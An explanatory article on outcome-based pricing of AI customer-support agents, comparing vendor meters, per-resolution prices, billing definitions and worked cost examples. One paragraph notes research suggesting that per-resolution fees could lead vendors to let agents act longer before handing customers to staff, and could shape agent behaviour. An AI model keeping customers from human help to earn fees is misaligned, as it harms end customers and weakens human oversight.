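# Outcome-based pricing of AI products

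## What is outcome-based pricing?

Outcome-based pricing, or outcome pricing, is a way of selling software in which the buyer pays only when the software achieves a result both sides agreed on beforehand. A company that sells a customer-service chatbot this way might charge 99 cents each time the chatbot resolves a question without help from staff, and nothing when it fails. Business software more often sells for a fixed fee per user. Outcome pricing has taken hold mainly in customer support, but it has also reached the makers of the underlying models. In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had begun offering such terms to some major customers.

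These vendors sell AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that takes several steps and uses other systems to finish a task. Salesforce's price list for its agents, *Agentforce Pricing*, gives the example of a shopper who asks where a parcel is. The agent asks for an email address, finds the order in the order management system and gives the shopper a delivery date. An agent's autonomy is how much of this work it does without a person approving or finishing it, and with what permissions. The vendor is the company selling the agent, the buyer is the company paying for it (here the shop), and the end customer is the person the agent deals with (here the shopper). The end customer doesn't sign a contract or pay for the agent, but under outcome pricing the buyer's bill often depends on what the end customer does next.

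### The four meters

The meter is the unit a vendor counts to work out a bill. The consultancy Bain sorts the newer meters for AI into effort, output and outcome. The older fee per user is a fourth type.

Under seat pricing, the buyer pays a fixed fee for each human user. Salesforce charges $125 per user per month for an add-on that gives employees unlimited use of its agents. An employee who never opens the product costs the buyer as much as one who uses it all day.

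Usage pricing, which Bain calls effort-based, charges for what the work consumes, regardless of the result. The unit may be minutes, credits or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a theoretical paper on handing tasks to AI agents, treats payment per token as the current standard for buying access to a model.

Under output pricing, the customer pays for each piece of work produced, whether or not it succeeded. Salesforce offers this pricing for its agents, at $2 per conversation or $0.10 per action, such as updating a customer's record. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* points out that on the per-conversation plan, a thirty-second password reset costs the same as a long billing dispute.

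Outcome pricing is a fee that the buyer owes only if the agreed result occurs. The best-known example is Fin, a support agent from the company Intercom, at $0.99 per resolution, a resolution being a conversation that counts as settled by the agent under the vendor's definition. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the vendor charges at most once per conversation, however many questions the agent answers, and charges nothing if the end customer asks for a person. (Intercom renamed itself after the product in May 2026, and a month later, as ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reported, Salesforce agreed to buy it.)

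Vendors do not use these terms consistently. Salesforce, for example, calls both its per-action and per-conversation fees "consumption-based" pricing. The line between usage and output is also sometimes unclear. To the vendor, an action is a finished piece of work, but a buyer who wanted one question answered may see the six actions it took only as effort. The Pricing Conundrum therefore treats the per-action fee as a step back towards usage.

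### Telling output from outcome

The boundary between output and outcome matters more, because it determines who loses money when the work is bad. Bain distinguishes the two by asking who carries the quality risk. Under output pricing the buyer carries it, because the vendor collects its fee even if the work turns out to be worthless, whereas a vendor paid by outcome earns nothing for a worthless result.

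Bain gives an example from sales, where a lead is a possible customer. A recommended lead is an output, and a qualified lead, one that has met some standard for being worth pursuing, is an outcome. If an agent recommends 100 leads and only ten qualify, a buyer paying per recommendation pays for all 100, while a buyer paying per qualified lead pays for ten.

Since April 2026, the software company HubSpot has charged $1 for each lead that its prospecting agent recommends. HubSpot presents this as outcome-based pricing, but by Bain's test it is output pricing, because the buyer owes the dollar whether or not the lead is any good. Intercom's Fin charges $9.99 for each qualified lead, and the company stresses in *Building outcome-based pricing for Fin for Sales* that the buyer, not Fin, decides what "qualified" means. The two products do different jobs, but if one in ten recommended leads met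 the buyer's standard, a qualified lead would cost about $10 under either pricing model. The $1 fee is cheaper if more leads than that qualify, and more expensive if fewer do.

Even charging per qualified lead leaves some of the risk with the buyer. The agent judges whether a prospect fits the buyer's criteria, and the buyer owes the $9.99 even if that prospect never buys anything. Sher also lists a $0.99 charge for a disqualification, when the agent turns away a prospect it finds does not fit. Bain's test therefore works better as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no question, and a buyer can apply it to any contract by checking which failures leave the vendor unpaid.

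### Direct use and capacity

A vendor can sell any of these units by direct use, where the buyer pays for what it consumes, or by capacity. A buyer of capacity prepays for or commits to a fixed amount and gets no refund for what it doesn't use. Bain finds that about four in five vendors introducing AI pricing choose capacity, and argues that much of what the industry calls usage-based pricing is actually capacity pricing. Its examples are the credits that Atlassian and Adobe sell for their AI features and the allowances that come with ServiceNow's AI features.

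Under outcome-based pricing, a buyer who pays in advance can still pay for outcomes that never happen. Salesforce introduced a price per resolution in July 2026 for a support product called Help Agent. A resolution costs $2 or, as Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* explains, 400 of the company's credits, which sell at $500 per 100,000. A buyer can pay as it goes or buy credits up front at a better rate, but unused credits do not roll over into the next contract term. Suppose a buyer prepays $500 at the list price, enough for 250 resolutions. If the agent completes only 125 before the term ends, and the buyer finds no other use for the credits, the remaining $250 is lost and each resolution has cost $4.

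Buyers accept such terms because they can budget for them. O'Reilly, who runs pricing at Intercom, says in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that the biggest problem with outcome pricing is the loss of predictability. The buyer doesn't know how many conversations will come in or what share of them a new agent will resolve.

### One month's bill under each meter

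The table below is based on a hypothetical buyer with 10,000 support conversations a month and an agent with a 60% resolution rate, which is the share of conversations it resolves without a human. The output and outcome rows use the list prices already given, $2 per conversation and $0.99 per resolution. The seat row is based on an assumed support team of 20 people at $125 each. The usage row is based on an assumed 20,000 tokens per conversation at $5 per million, or ten cents, with failed conversations running as long as successful ones.

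Now let the resolution rate fall to 30%, perhaps because the buyer has launched a product that its help pages do not yet cover.

| Meter | Bill at 60% resolved | Bill at 30% resolved | Cost per resolved conversation, at 60% and at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat (20 users, assumed, at $125) | $2,500 | $2,500 | $0.42, then $0.83 |
| Usage (200 million tokens at $5 per million, all assumed) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0.17, then $0.33 |
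| Output ($2 per conversation) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $3.33, then $6.67 |
| Outcome ($0.99 per resolution) | $5,940 | $2,970 | $0.99, then $0.99 |

This table is a poor guide to which pricing unit is cheapest, because its rows describe different products from different vendors. The token row covers only the raw model, not the software needed to turn it into a working support agent. The choice of unit also greatly affects the bill within a single row. At Salesforce's $0.10 per action, 10,000 parcel enquiries of two actions each would cost $2,000, a tenth of the per-conversation bill.

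When the resolution rate halves, three of the bills stay the same, so the cost of each resolved conversation doubles. The outcome-based bill is the number of conversations times the resolution rate times the price, so it halves too. Salesforce's prices make a cleaner comparison because it charges $2 on both its per-conversation and per-resolution plans. The buyer pays $20,000 in either month on the per-conversation plan, compared with $12,000 in the good month and $6,000 in the bad one on the per-resolution plan.

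The vendor's income after computing costs falls by a larger share than the buyer's bill. Suppose the vendor charging $0.99 has to buy those 200 million tokens itself. Its computing cost is $1,000 in both months, so what remains falls 60%, from $4,940 to $1,970, while the bill falls by half. If the resolution rate dropped below about 10%, the vendor would lose money on this buyer. "We now carry a lot of the risk," O'Reilly told Stripe.

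The bad month also affects the buyer, whose staff now have to handle 7,000 conversations instead of 4,000, and the vendor does not cover their wages. Outcome pricing only spares the buyer from paying the vendor for failures. If the agent improves to 90%, the outcome bill rises to $8,910, while the other three bills again stay the same.

### Payment by result before AI

Outcome-based pricing is older than AI. Lawyers have long taken cases for a contingency fee, usually a share of the money recovered, which the client owes only if the case succeeds.

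Online advertising went through a similar sequence of pricing models. Advertisers first paid per impression, meaning each time a page displayed their advertisement. *Double Marginalization in Performance-Based Advertising* describes how pay-per-click, pay-per-call and pay-per-sale then displaced that model. *Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising*, by Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra, analyses a version in which the advertiser pays only when someone takes a specific action, such as filling out a form or completing a purchase. An impression is an output and a sale is an outcome, while a click, like a qualified lead, falls somewhere between the two.

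The nearest forerunner is the outsourced call centre, which did the same work as today's support agents. *Call Center Outsourcing Contracts Under Information Asymmetry* draws on the contracts of one large call-centre company, which included payment per unit of time and payment per call, the equivalents of usage and output pricing. *Call Center Outsourcing* analyses payment per call resolved, which it describes as already common. In its model, the call centre chooses how many people to employ and how much effort they put into each call. Payment per resolved call can lead to the right staffing level, but the quality of service is still lower than would be best for the call centre and its client combined. This result comes from a mathematical model of human call centres, but it is a reason not to assume that paying for resolutions automatically produces good service.

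AI agents made outcome-based pricing more practical for software, but the pricing model is older. The support-agent company Sierra says in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that autonomous agents enable "an entirely new pricing model", yet its own comparison table gives online marketing paid per conversion as an example of the same model. If a program only drafts replies for a support worker, charging per settled complaint makes little sense, because the worker decides what to send and the vendor's fee would depend on that person's judgement. Once the program conducts the whole conversation, the vendor controls enough of the work to tie its fee to the result.

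Bain's *Per-Seat Software Pricing Isn’t Dead, but New Models Are Gaining Steam* gives two reasons why per-seat pricing has come under strain. Charging by the seat suited software that made employees more productive, because a growing customer hired more people and bought more seats. But an agent that does the work with little human involvement may reduce the number of seats the buyer needs, so the vendor can lose revenue by improving its product. The vendor also pays each time an AI model runs, so heavy users on a flat fee can cost it money in a way they did not with ordinary software. Only the first reason supports charging for outcomes in particular, because a vendor worried about computing costs could just as well charge by the token.

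AI safety researchers are interested in these contracts because a payment rule may affect how much a system is allowed to do alone. A vendor that usually earns nothing when a conversation passes to a person has a reason to let its agent do more before it hands over. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) argues that a vendor's commercial interests can also influence the agent's own behaviour, by design or through training, but calls its evidence preliminary.

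## Who charges for resolved support tickets, and how much?

Outcome pricing took hold in customer support because the work divides into countable tickets, and many buyers already know roughly what it costs to have an employee handle one. In late 2026, list prices run from $0.50 to $2 per resolution, excluding the seats and subscriptions that several vendors also require. Each vendor defines a resolution differently, so the same price doesn't buy quite the same thing from every vendor.

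### Why Intercom did not charge by the seat

Intercom already sold customer-service software by the seat when it launched Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution, and it has not changed the price since. *The Digital Payroll* (2026), from the investment firm Activant, instead reports that Intercom cut the price from $2 to $0.99. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, gives $0.99 as the launch price and is probably the better source.

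O'Reilly says Intercom first considered charging per seat. But if Fin worked as well as the company expected, a buyer with 1,000 support staff might eventually need only 200, and Intercom would lose four-fifths of its seat income from that buyer.

Zendesk's *Plans and pricing* listed a mid-range seat at $115 a month in 2024. A vendor that loses one such seat needs about 117 resolutions a month at $0.99 each to replace the income, or roughly six per working day. If a support worker closes more tickets than that, the vendor would earn more by charging for each resolution than for the seat, at least before computing costs.

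The next candidate was a fee per conversation. O'Reilly says buyers in early 2023 were reluctant to pay for something that might not work, because few trusted an AI agent to answer correctly. Lynch, Intercom's vice-president of engineering, adds that charging per conversation tends to turn sales talks into an argument about how low the price can go, while a vendor that charges the cost of the AI model plus a margin has to defend the margin. Charging for results removes, or at least delays, those arguments.

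Of these reasons, only distrust of the agent should fade as agents improve. If an agent resolved nearly every conversation, the bill would be almost the same whether the vendor charged per conversation or per resolution at the same price, so the buyer would have little reason to insist on paying by result. Intercom, however, would worry more about losing seats.

Intercom still charges by the seat for the software that human staff use, and charges separately for Fin. According to Sher, every Intercom plan includes access to Fin, but buyers pay for it only if they use it and can set a hard limit on the number of resolutions. The $0.99 price covers chat and email. Buyers who want Fin to answer the phone, or who have very high volumes, have to ask for a price.

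### Zendesk's three announcements

Zendesk, an older and larger help-desk company, has announced outcome pricing three times, and the press has sometimes mistaken the second announcement for the first.

On August 28, 2024, Zendesk (2024) declared itself the first company in its industry to offer outcome-based pricing for AI agents. The claim is incorrect, because Fin had been sold per resolution since 2023. Zendesk had applied its new prices since July 10 to buyers who started using its AI agents on or after April 16, while existing users of its bots moved to them at their first renewal after July 10. Zendesk had previously based its charges on monthly active users and on resolutions by an earlier product called Answer Bot.

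Under Zendesk's 2024 price list, a buyer who committed to 100 resolutions paid $1.50 each, and the price fell in steps to $1.00 for commitments above 5,000. Resolutions without a commitment cost $2. Each seat came with 5, 10 or 15 resolutions a month, depending on the plan, so a team of 20 on a middle plan got 200 a month before paying extra. Computer Weekly's *Zendesk debuts outcome-based pricing for AI agents* reported the same $1.50 and $2 prices and that Zendesk would not charge for a query its AI agent had to escalate.

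Like Intercom, Zendesk risked losing paid seats. Kirkpatrick (2024), in *Zendesk Announces Outcome-based Pricing Model for AI Agents*, predicted that the company would need to get buyers using its agents quickly to make up for the seats they might cancel. Within three months, Zendesk had introduced a plan that let buyers shift their budget between seats and resolutions without renegotiating their contracts (The Letter Two, *Zendesk Unveils AI Dynamic Pricing Plan to Make Service Automation More Flexible*, 2024).

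The second announcement came at Zendesk's annual conference in May 2026. By then, Zendesk had spent almost two years carrying the risk of costs that it could not recover from customers. TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* nevertheless described the announcement as the introduction of a new model and the first time a company like Zendesk had taken that risk. Nicastro (2026), *At Relate 2026, Zendesk Launches AI Agents Priced on Resolutions, Not Seats*, describes an expansion of existing pricing, although its headline could suggest otherwise. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* likewise calls it a "continued push".

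Since May 18, 2026, Zendesk has charged only for resolutions that pass a check by a language model. It also stopped selling a set number of resolutions. Buyers on the new terms have a dollar allowance, which each billable resolution draws down, and Zendesk refers them to its sales staff for the rates. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* puts the rate at roughly $1.20 to $1.50 per resolution for buyers who commit to a volume. That is no cheaper than in 2024, although resolutions that fail the check are now free.

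Zendesk's third announcement, in November 2026, introduced Zendesk Unlimited, a plan with no charge for seats. The buyer sets an "Outcome Budget", which Zendesk draws on as outcomes occur. Prices start at $0.99 for a support issue and $0.15 for a back-office task, according to Tutova (2026) in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*. The plan is in early access, and the older plans remain on sale at $1.50 per resolution with a commitment and $2 without one. Mitchell (2026), in *Zendesk launches outcome AI platform with new pricing*, calls the removal of seat limits a notable change in a market where charging per user is still common.

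Zendesk's Unlimited plan charges $0.99 for each issue resolved "by AI, a human, or both". The buyer therefore pays for conversations that its own staff resolve, which cost nothing beyond seat fees under the older plans.

Whether that is a good deal depends on how much the AI agent does. One example is the buyer with 10,000 conversations a month and a support team of 20, assuming somebody eventually resolves every conversation.

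- On an older plan, the buyer pays $2,300 for seats at the 2024 price of $115. If the agent resolves 60% of conversations, 200 of those 6,000 resolutions come with the seats and the other 5,800 cost $8,700 at $1.50. The total is $11,000.
- On Unlimited, at the lowest advertised price, the bill is $9,900 whatever the agent's share.

The two plans cost the same when the agent resolves about 53% of conversations. At 30% the older plan costs $6,500, and at 90% it costs $15,500 unless the buyer cancels some seats. Discounts would move the break-even point, and "from $0.99" means the price could be higher. But Zendesk's income on Unlimited no longer depends on whether software or a person resolves a conversation, which is a real change from the pricing it announced in 2024.

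### The cheapest list price, and vendors without one

HubSpot sells marketing and sales software that includes a support agent. Activant reports that HubSpot moved the agent to $0.50 per resolved conversation in April 2026, about half the price of Fin. Buyers also need a HubSpot subscription, and Sacra's *AI support moves to per-resolution pricing* describes the agent as running on credits within the Professional and Enterprise plans. Because HubSpot already earns money from subscriptions, it can afford to charge less for the agent, so the price may be a poor guide to what a resolution costs to produce.

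Sierra sells mainly through negotiated contracts and has no list price. In its December 2024 statement on pricing, Sierra said it agrees the billable outcomes with each buyer in advance. An outcome could be a resolved support conversation, a customer persuaded not to cancel, or an extra sale. The price can vary with the difficulty of the work, since a quick answer replaces much less labour than a 20-minute call with a technical specialist. Sierra usually charges nothing for an escalation.

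In the same statement, Sierra suggests charging per conversation, regardless of the result, for agents that only greet callers and route them to the right place. Such an agent would almost never earn a resolution fee. Sierra will also combine both kinds of fee in one contract. It doesn't charge for seats, which it uses as a selling point against older rivals, and it advises buyers to ask any vendor that does how much the seat bill will shrink once the AI agent is working.

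Decagon and Ada, two other specialists in AI support agents, also negotiate their prices instead of publishing them. The largest buyers are the most likely to negotiate, so the list prices of Fin, Zendesk and HubSpot are better evidence of what small and medium-sized buyers pay than of what large ones pay.

Even less is known about OpenAI's offer to let some major customers pay only for completed tasks. The Information gives handling a support interaction as an example of such a task. TNW reported that OpenAI had not announced the arrangement and that its terms, customers and prices were unknown. Outsiders therefore can't tell how OpenAI defines a completed task, or whether customers must also commit to a minimum spend.

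The offer is still significant because OpenAI has mostly sold its models by the token. TNW cites the extreme case of a developer who ran a hundred agents in parallel and used $1.3 million worth of tokens in thirty days. If customers paid only for completed tasks, OpenAI would bear the cost of failed attempts. That cost would be lower for OpenAI than for a support company that buys its tokens at retail, because OpenAI pays only for the computing. TNW doubts that the approach will extend easily beyond support, because it is often a matter of judgement whether a longer task with many steps is complete.

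Prices per resolution cluster around a dollar, and the price of a human-handled ticket seems a more likely anchor than the cost of failures, which TNW suggests. O'Reilly told Stripe that buyers often know what a human resolution costs them and compare Fin's price with that. Failures add only cents to the computing cost of each success. If one attempt costs the vendor *c* and a share *r* of attempts succeed, each success has to cover *c*/*r*. At the ten cents of computing per conversation assumed earlier, an agent that resolves 60% of conversations needs only about 17 cents per success, though vendors have other costs too.

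### List prices compared

The table gives public prices as of early December 2026. It includes Salesforce's Help Agent for comparison.

| Vendor and product | Billed unit | List price | Date | What else the buyer must buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom, Fin | Resolution, or a planned handoff to staff | $0.99 | 2023 | An Intercom plan with seats for staff; no charge if Fin goes unused |
| Zendesk, older plans | Resolution by the AI agent | $1.50 with a commitment, $2 without | July 2024 | Seats, at $55 to $115 a month in 2024; at least 100 resolutions in advance for the lower price |
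| Zendesk Unlimited | Issue resolved by AI, staff or both; back-office task | From $0.99; from $0.15 | November 2026 (early access) | An outcome budget; no seats |
| HubSpot, support agent | Resolved conversation | $0.50 | April 2026 | A Professional or Enterprise plan |
| Salesforce, Help Agent | Resolution | $2 | July 2026 | Prepaid credits are optional |
| Sierra | Outcome set by contract, sometimes a conversation | No public price | December 2024 (statement) | No seats; other terms by contract |
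| Decagon; Ada | Set by contract | No public price | No public date | Set by contract |
| OpenAI | Completed task | Not public | August 2026 (press report) | Not public |

The last column can matter more than the price. A small shop with two Zendesk seats at $115 pays $230 a month even if its AI agent resolves nothing, and that includes 20 resolutions. If it needs 100 a month and buys the other 80 at $2, it spends $390, or $3.90 per resolution. The seats also cover the software its two employees use, so only part of the $230 is a cost of the agent, but a buyer comparing Zendesk with Sierra still needs to consider the whole bill.

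### Annual buckets and overages

Most vendors make the bill more predictable by selling resolutions in bulk. The buyer gets a discount for committing to a set number of resolutions, and any it uses beyond that number count as overage.

Monthly commitments suit businesses with steady demand. O'Reilly gives the example of a tax business whose enquiries jump every April. Suppose its agent resolves 1,000 conversations in most months and 13,000 in April, or 24,000 over the year. If it commits to 1,000 a month, half the year's resolutions are overages. If it commits to 13,000 a month, it pays for 156,000 resolutions and uses fewer than one in six. At $0.99 per resolution, it pays about $154,000 for the year, and the resolutions it uses account for about $24,000 of that.

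Intercom's solution was the annual bucket, a fixed number of resolutions that the buyer can use at any time during the year. The tax business buys 24,000 and uses more than half of them in April. Lynch says the request reached the engineers in November 2024 and the product was ready the following February. Intercom rushed because it thought it was losing sales.

Zendesk's 2024 terms let a buyer's allocation run for up to a year before it expired, which was not so different from Intercom's terms, although O'Reilly presents the monthly commitment as the industry's normal practice. The two companies differed more in how they priced overages. A Zendesk buyer with a big enough commitment paid $1.00 per resolution within it and $2 for each one beyond it. Intercom applies any agreed discount to overages as well, so a buyer unsure of its resolution rate can commit to a cautious number, although it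 may miss the larger discounts that Intercom gives for larger commitments.

Buyers can also refuse overages. Zendesk has let buyers cap their monthly resolutions since July 2024, and its 2026 terms let them either pay for the excess or pause the features that use up the allowance. Pausing keeps spending within budget, but the support team then has to take the conversations the AI agent would have handled, quite possibly in the busiest month of the year. Unused allowance does not carry over into the next period.

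Intercom now also lets buyers who bought too many seats and too few resolutions move money from one to the other. O'Reilly says some buyers realized within a couple of months that they needed fewer staff than they had thought. Moving the money means they don't pay for empty seats, but it stays with Intercom, so a buyer that cuts its support team mid-contract saves on wages and not necessarily on software.

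### What a human-handled ticket costs

Sacra, which researches private technology companies, estimates that a support case costs about $10 to $15 when a human handles it and $0.99 to $1.50, about a tenth as much, when an AI agent resolves it. But Activant reports that the research firm Gartner forecasts that by 2030 the full cost of an AI resolution could exceed $3, more than many offshore human agents cost.

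The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to. Gartner's figure implies that many offshore workers handle a ticket for less than $3, so Sacra's $10 to $15 can't describe them. Differences in wages and speed are enough to explain the gap. In an invented example, a worker who costs $30 an hour and closes three tickets an hour costs $10 per ticket, while one who costs $10 an hour and closes four costs $2.50. Every list price in the table looks cheap compared with the first worker, but Salesforce's $2 saves very little compared with the second. A few dollars per ticket for setup and supervision would eliminate Fin's savings over the second worker too.

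Gartner's forecast is also for the full cost, whereas a list price is only the vendor's fee. Buyers of AI agents still pay people to write help pages, connect the agent to other systems and check its answers. In 2024 TechTarget reported that the analyst Liz Miller saw pricing for AI support as a black box, in which neither customers nor vendors really knew what the customer would end up paying, especially compared with human agents. Public price lists have since made the fee clearer, but not the rest of the cost.

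Average costs also mislead because AI agents tend to resolve the easier tickets. Suppose a buyer's 10,000 monthly tickets cost $10 each on average, for a total of $100,000, and Fin resolves 6,000 of them for $5,940. If those 6,000 were average tickets, staff costs would fall by $60,000 and the buyer would save about $54,000. But if the remaining 4,000 are harder and cost $15 each, staff would still cost $60,000 and the buyer would save about $34,000, more than a third less.

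The buyer gets even the smaller saving only if it cuts staff or avoids hiring, because an employee with fewer tickets to answer draws the same salary. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, has said that his company removed 4,000 customer-service roles in favour of AI agents, according to ITPro. A buyer that keeps its whole team pays for both the staff and the agent, so any benefit has to come from faster answers or the other work its staff can now do.

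### Salesforce buys Fin

On June 15, 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. It expected the deal to close between November 2026 and January 2027 if regulators approved it.

The purchase appears to have closed early, since Salesforce counted Fin among its "latest Agents" in the results it published on December 2, 2026, when it totalled the work its agents had done in the quarter to October 31. Salesforce therefore seems to have two support agents priced per resolution, one at $0.99 and the other at $2. When it announced the deal, it described Fin as especially suitable for smaller companies that want to get started quickly, and its own Agentforce range as more customisable.

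Fin's size at the time of the deal gives some idea of how much money outcome pricing brings in. Verdict's *Salesforce to acquire Fin for $3.6bn to expand AI agent services* cites company figures of more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue for the whole company, more than two million customer conversations a week and an average resolution rate of 76%. Fin had more than 30,000 business customers, but ITPro reports the 76% rate for only about 12,000 of them, presumably those that used the AI agent.

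Two million conversations a week is 104 million a year. If Fin resolved 76% of them at the list price of $0.99, it would have earned about $78 million, roughly a fifth of the company's recurring revenue. Charging $0.99 for every conversation, resolved or not, would have brought in only $103 million. The estimate is rough, since discounts would lower it, while phone calls and the $9.99 sales leads would raise it. But unless the volume was far above two million a week, the company best known for charging by result still earned most of its money in other ways, probably from seats.

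Zendesk reported $200 million of recurring revenue from AI in 2025 and nearly 20,000 AI customers, according to Nicastro, or about $10,000 per customer per year. If all of that had come from resolutions at $1.50 each, the average customer would have bought about 550 a month. The true number is probably lower, because Zendesk also sells AI tools that assist human staff.

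## How does a vendor decide that a ticket was resolved?

A support vendor rarely finds out whether an end customer's problem was solved, because many people never write back to say that an answer worked. Vendors instead infer a resolution from the conversation, often from the lack of further messages. Fin, Zendesk, HubSpot and Salesforce all treat silence as a sign of success, but they differ in how long they wait and in what cancels the charge.

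### Fin

Sher describes two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the end customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after the last answer without asking for more help. The buyer pays $0.99 for either kind, though people often think Fin charges only for confirmed resolutions.

The rule works as follows:

1. Fin has to give an actual answer. Responding to a greeting doesn't count, and neither does admitting that it has no answer.
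2. Fin's last message has to be an answer. If it asks a clarifying question and the end customer never replies, the buyer pays nothing.
3. The end customer must not ask for more help after that answer. If they ask a follow-up question, Fin can still earn its fee by answering that one too.
4. Intercom charges once for the whole conversation.
5. If the end customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom takes the charge off the bill, even if a new billing period has begun.

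If a customer finds Fin's answer useless and closes the chat without saying so, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution and the buyer pays $0.99. If Fin detects frustration in the customer's messages and passes the conversation to a person, the buyer pays nothing. Sher advises buyers to set up escalation rules that catch this frustration.

Even asking for a person does not always cancel the charge. Some buyers have Fin collect information before it brings in staff. If the end customer asks for a person and then goes quiet at that stage, Intercom still counts a resolution. It also counts one if Fin has answered and an employee then takes over unprompted. (Planned handoffs are billable too, as a separate kind of outcome.)

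The refund in step 5 applies only within the same conversation. If the end customer gives up on the chat and phones the company the next day, the charge stands, and an employee still has to deal with the problem.

### Zendesk

Zendesk waits until 72 hours have passed without a follow-up from the end customer. It then uses a second language model to assess from the conversation whether the AI agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass, which it calls verified resolutions, but not for those that fail, which it calls contained resolutions.

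Zendesk (2026) introduced these names in May 2026, along with two classes for conversations that the agent did not finish. The table applies all four to an invented month of 1,000 conversations.

| Class | What happened | Conversations | Billable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | Only small talk or system replies | 100 | No |
| Assisted escalation | The agent helped, then a person finished the work | 300 | No |
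| Contained | Nobody asked for more help, but the conversation failed the check | 200 | No |
| Verified | Nobody asked for more help, and the conversation passed the check | 400 | Yes |

Zendesk used to calculate its automated resolution rate by dividing verified resolutions by all conversations. Since May 18, it has counted contained resolutions as well. For 1,000 conversations with 400 verified and 200 contained resolutions, this raises the rate from 40% to 60%, although the agent has done nothing differently. Zendesk still bills for only the 400 verified resolutions, or $600 at $1.50 each. It warned buyers that their rates might rise, and said the change would show them how much work their agents were handling.

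The extra 200 conversations are the ones Zendesk's model did not confirm as resolved. Zendesk's guide *Automated resolution rate* advises buyers to leave out "contained" interactions in which the user gives up. Some contained conversations may well have ended well for the user, so 60% isn't necessarily too high. But a buyer who compares this year's rate with an old report, or with another vendor's rate, could mistake a new formula for a better agent. Zendesk's chief executive told Tutova that AI agents resolve 80 to 90% of support interactions at its most advanced customers. Under the new formula, a figure like that could include conversations the model did not confirm.

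Zendesk used a model to check chatbot responses before it introduced the names. Its August 2024 rules required the model to confirm that a response was relevant, which is a lower standard, because a relevant reply can still fail to solve the problem. The rules required no such check for automatic emails that suggested help articles, and Zendesk could count one as a resolution if the end customer clicked on an article and nobody replied publicly for 72 hours. Before the May 2026 change, the default wait was shorter for chats on Zendesk's advanced plan, which it assessed two hours after the first message.

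According to TechRadar, Zendesk said a dedicated evaluation model would verify every resolution "independently". The model may be independent of the agent, but it belongs to Zendesk, which bills for the resolutions. This is also true under Zendesk's newer Unlimited plan. The software company Atlassian also uses its own language model. Its *About customer service agent resolutions* says the model must judge a conversation resolved before it counts, although Atlassian does not yet charge for these resolutions.

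### HubSpot and Salesforce

HubSpot counts a conversation as resolved when it meets two conditions, according to the company's *Understand the customer agent*. The support agent must have sent at least one reply that shares a source, such as a help article, or performs an action, such as resetting a password. The end customer must also not have triggered a handoff to a person within 72 hours of their last message. Customers trigger a handoff by asking for a person or by writing something that matches a handoff phrase or guideline the buyer has set up. If one of the buyer's employees takes over unprompted, HubSpot still counts a resolution. The published rule includes no check of whether the reply was correct.

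HubSpot finalizes the result at the end of the 72 hours, and a later complaint or request for a person does not change it. A later email reply from the end customer reopens the conversation, and HubSpot can charge again if the agent resolves it again. In the same situation, Fin would refund the first charge.

Prasad Raje, who runs Salesforce's Help Agent, gave Martin the formal rule for counting a ticket as resolved. The end customer and the agent must exchange at least two turns of messages, and the end customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. The session must also end without the end customer escalating, unless the final feedback is explicitly positive. If the end customer goes quiet, the session times out after two hours in chat or ten minutes on the phone, and Salesforce bills $2.

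At launch, Salesforce promised no charge if the end customer "asks for a human or walks away unhappy", but the formal rule is less generous. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje answered that Salesforce can't see why people leave or what they do next. The buyer therefore pays $2 for an unhappy person who says nothing. The last condition also seems to permit a charge when someone asks for a person but still gives the session a good rating.

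### Four conversations under four rules

If an end customer gets a correct answer and says thank you, all four vendors can charge. Their rules differ more when the answer is bad. Suppose a shopper reports a broken kettle, answers a question from the agent and receives a link to an outdated returns page. The table shows four ways the conversation could continue, and the agent has not solved the problem in any of them.

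| What happens next | Fin | Zendesk | HubSpot | Salesforce Help Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper gives up and never returns | Billed | Billed if the model accepts the answer | Billed | Billed after two hours |
| The shopper types "that didn't help" and leaves | Free if Fin escalates; billed if it answers again and hears nothing | Free if the model notices | Billed, unless the words match a handoff phrase | Free |
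| The shopper says nothing, then returns to the conversation on day five | Refunded | Billed if it passed the check on day three | Billed, perhaps twice | Billed after two hours |
| An employee spots the mistake and takes over unprompted | Billed | Free | Billed | Billed, on a literal reading |

HubSpot can charge in all four cases, though at about half Fin's price. In three of the four cases, buyers under Zendesk's rule depend on the model to detect a bad answer, even though the rule looks the most protective. The out-of-date page is difficult to detect if the model reads only the conversation, which contains a polite request followed by a plausible link.

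None of the four vendors waits as long as many buyers would before counting a case as resolved. *Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that many contact centres treat a case as resolved only if the end customer doesn't call back within 30 days. By that standard, the case of the shopper who returned on day five was not resolved.

Short summaries of these rules can mislead buyers. In Mitchell's comparison, Salesforce counts a resolution when the end customer says the case was resolved, but Raje's definition also covers people who say nothing. Crescendo, another vendor in the comparison, requires both a closed ticket and a rise in the end customer's satisfaction during the conversation.

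### The price of a problem truly solved

A false resolution raises the real price of the true ones. If a vendor bills *n* resolutions at price *p*, and a share *f* of them are false, the buyer pays *np* for *n*(1 − *f*) solved problems. Each one therefore costs

*p* / (1 − *f*)

If 20% of Fin's billed resolutions did not actually solve the customer's problem, its price of $0.99 per resolution would work out to about $1.24 per problem solved. Its reported average resolution rate of 76% would fall to about 61%.

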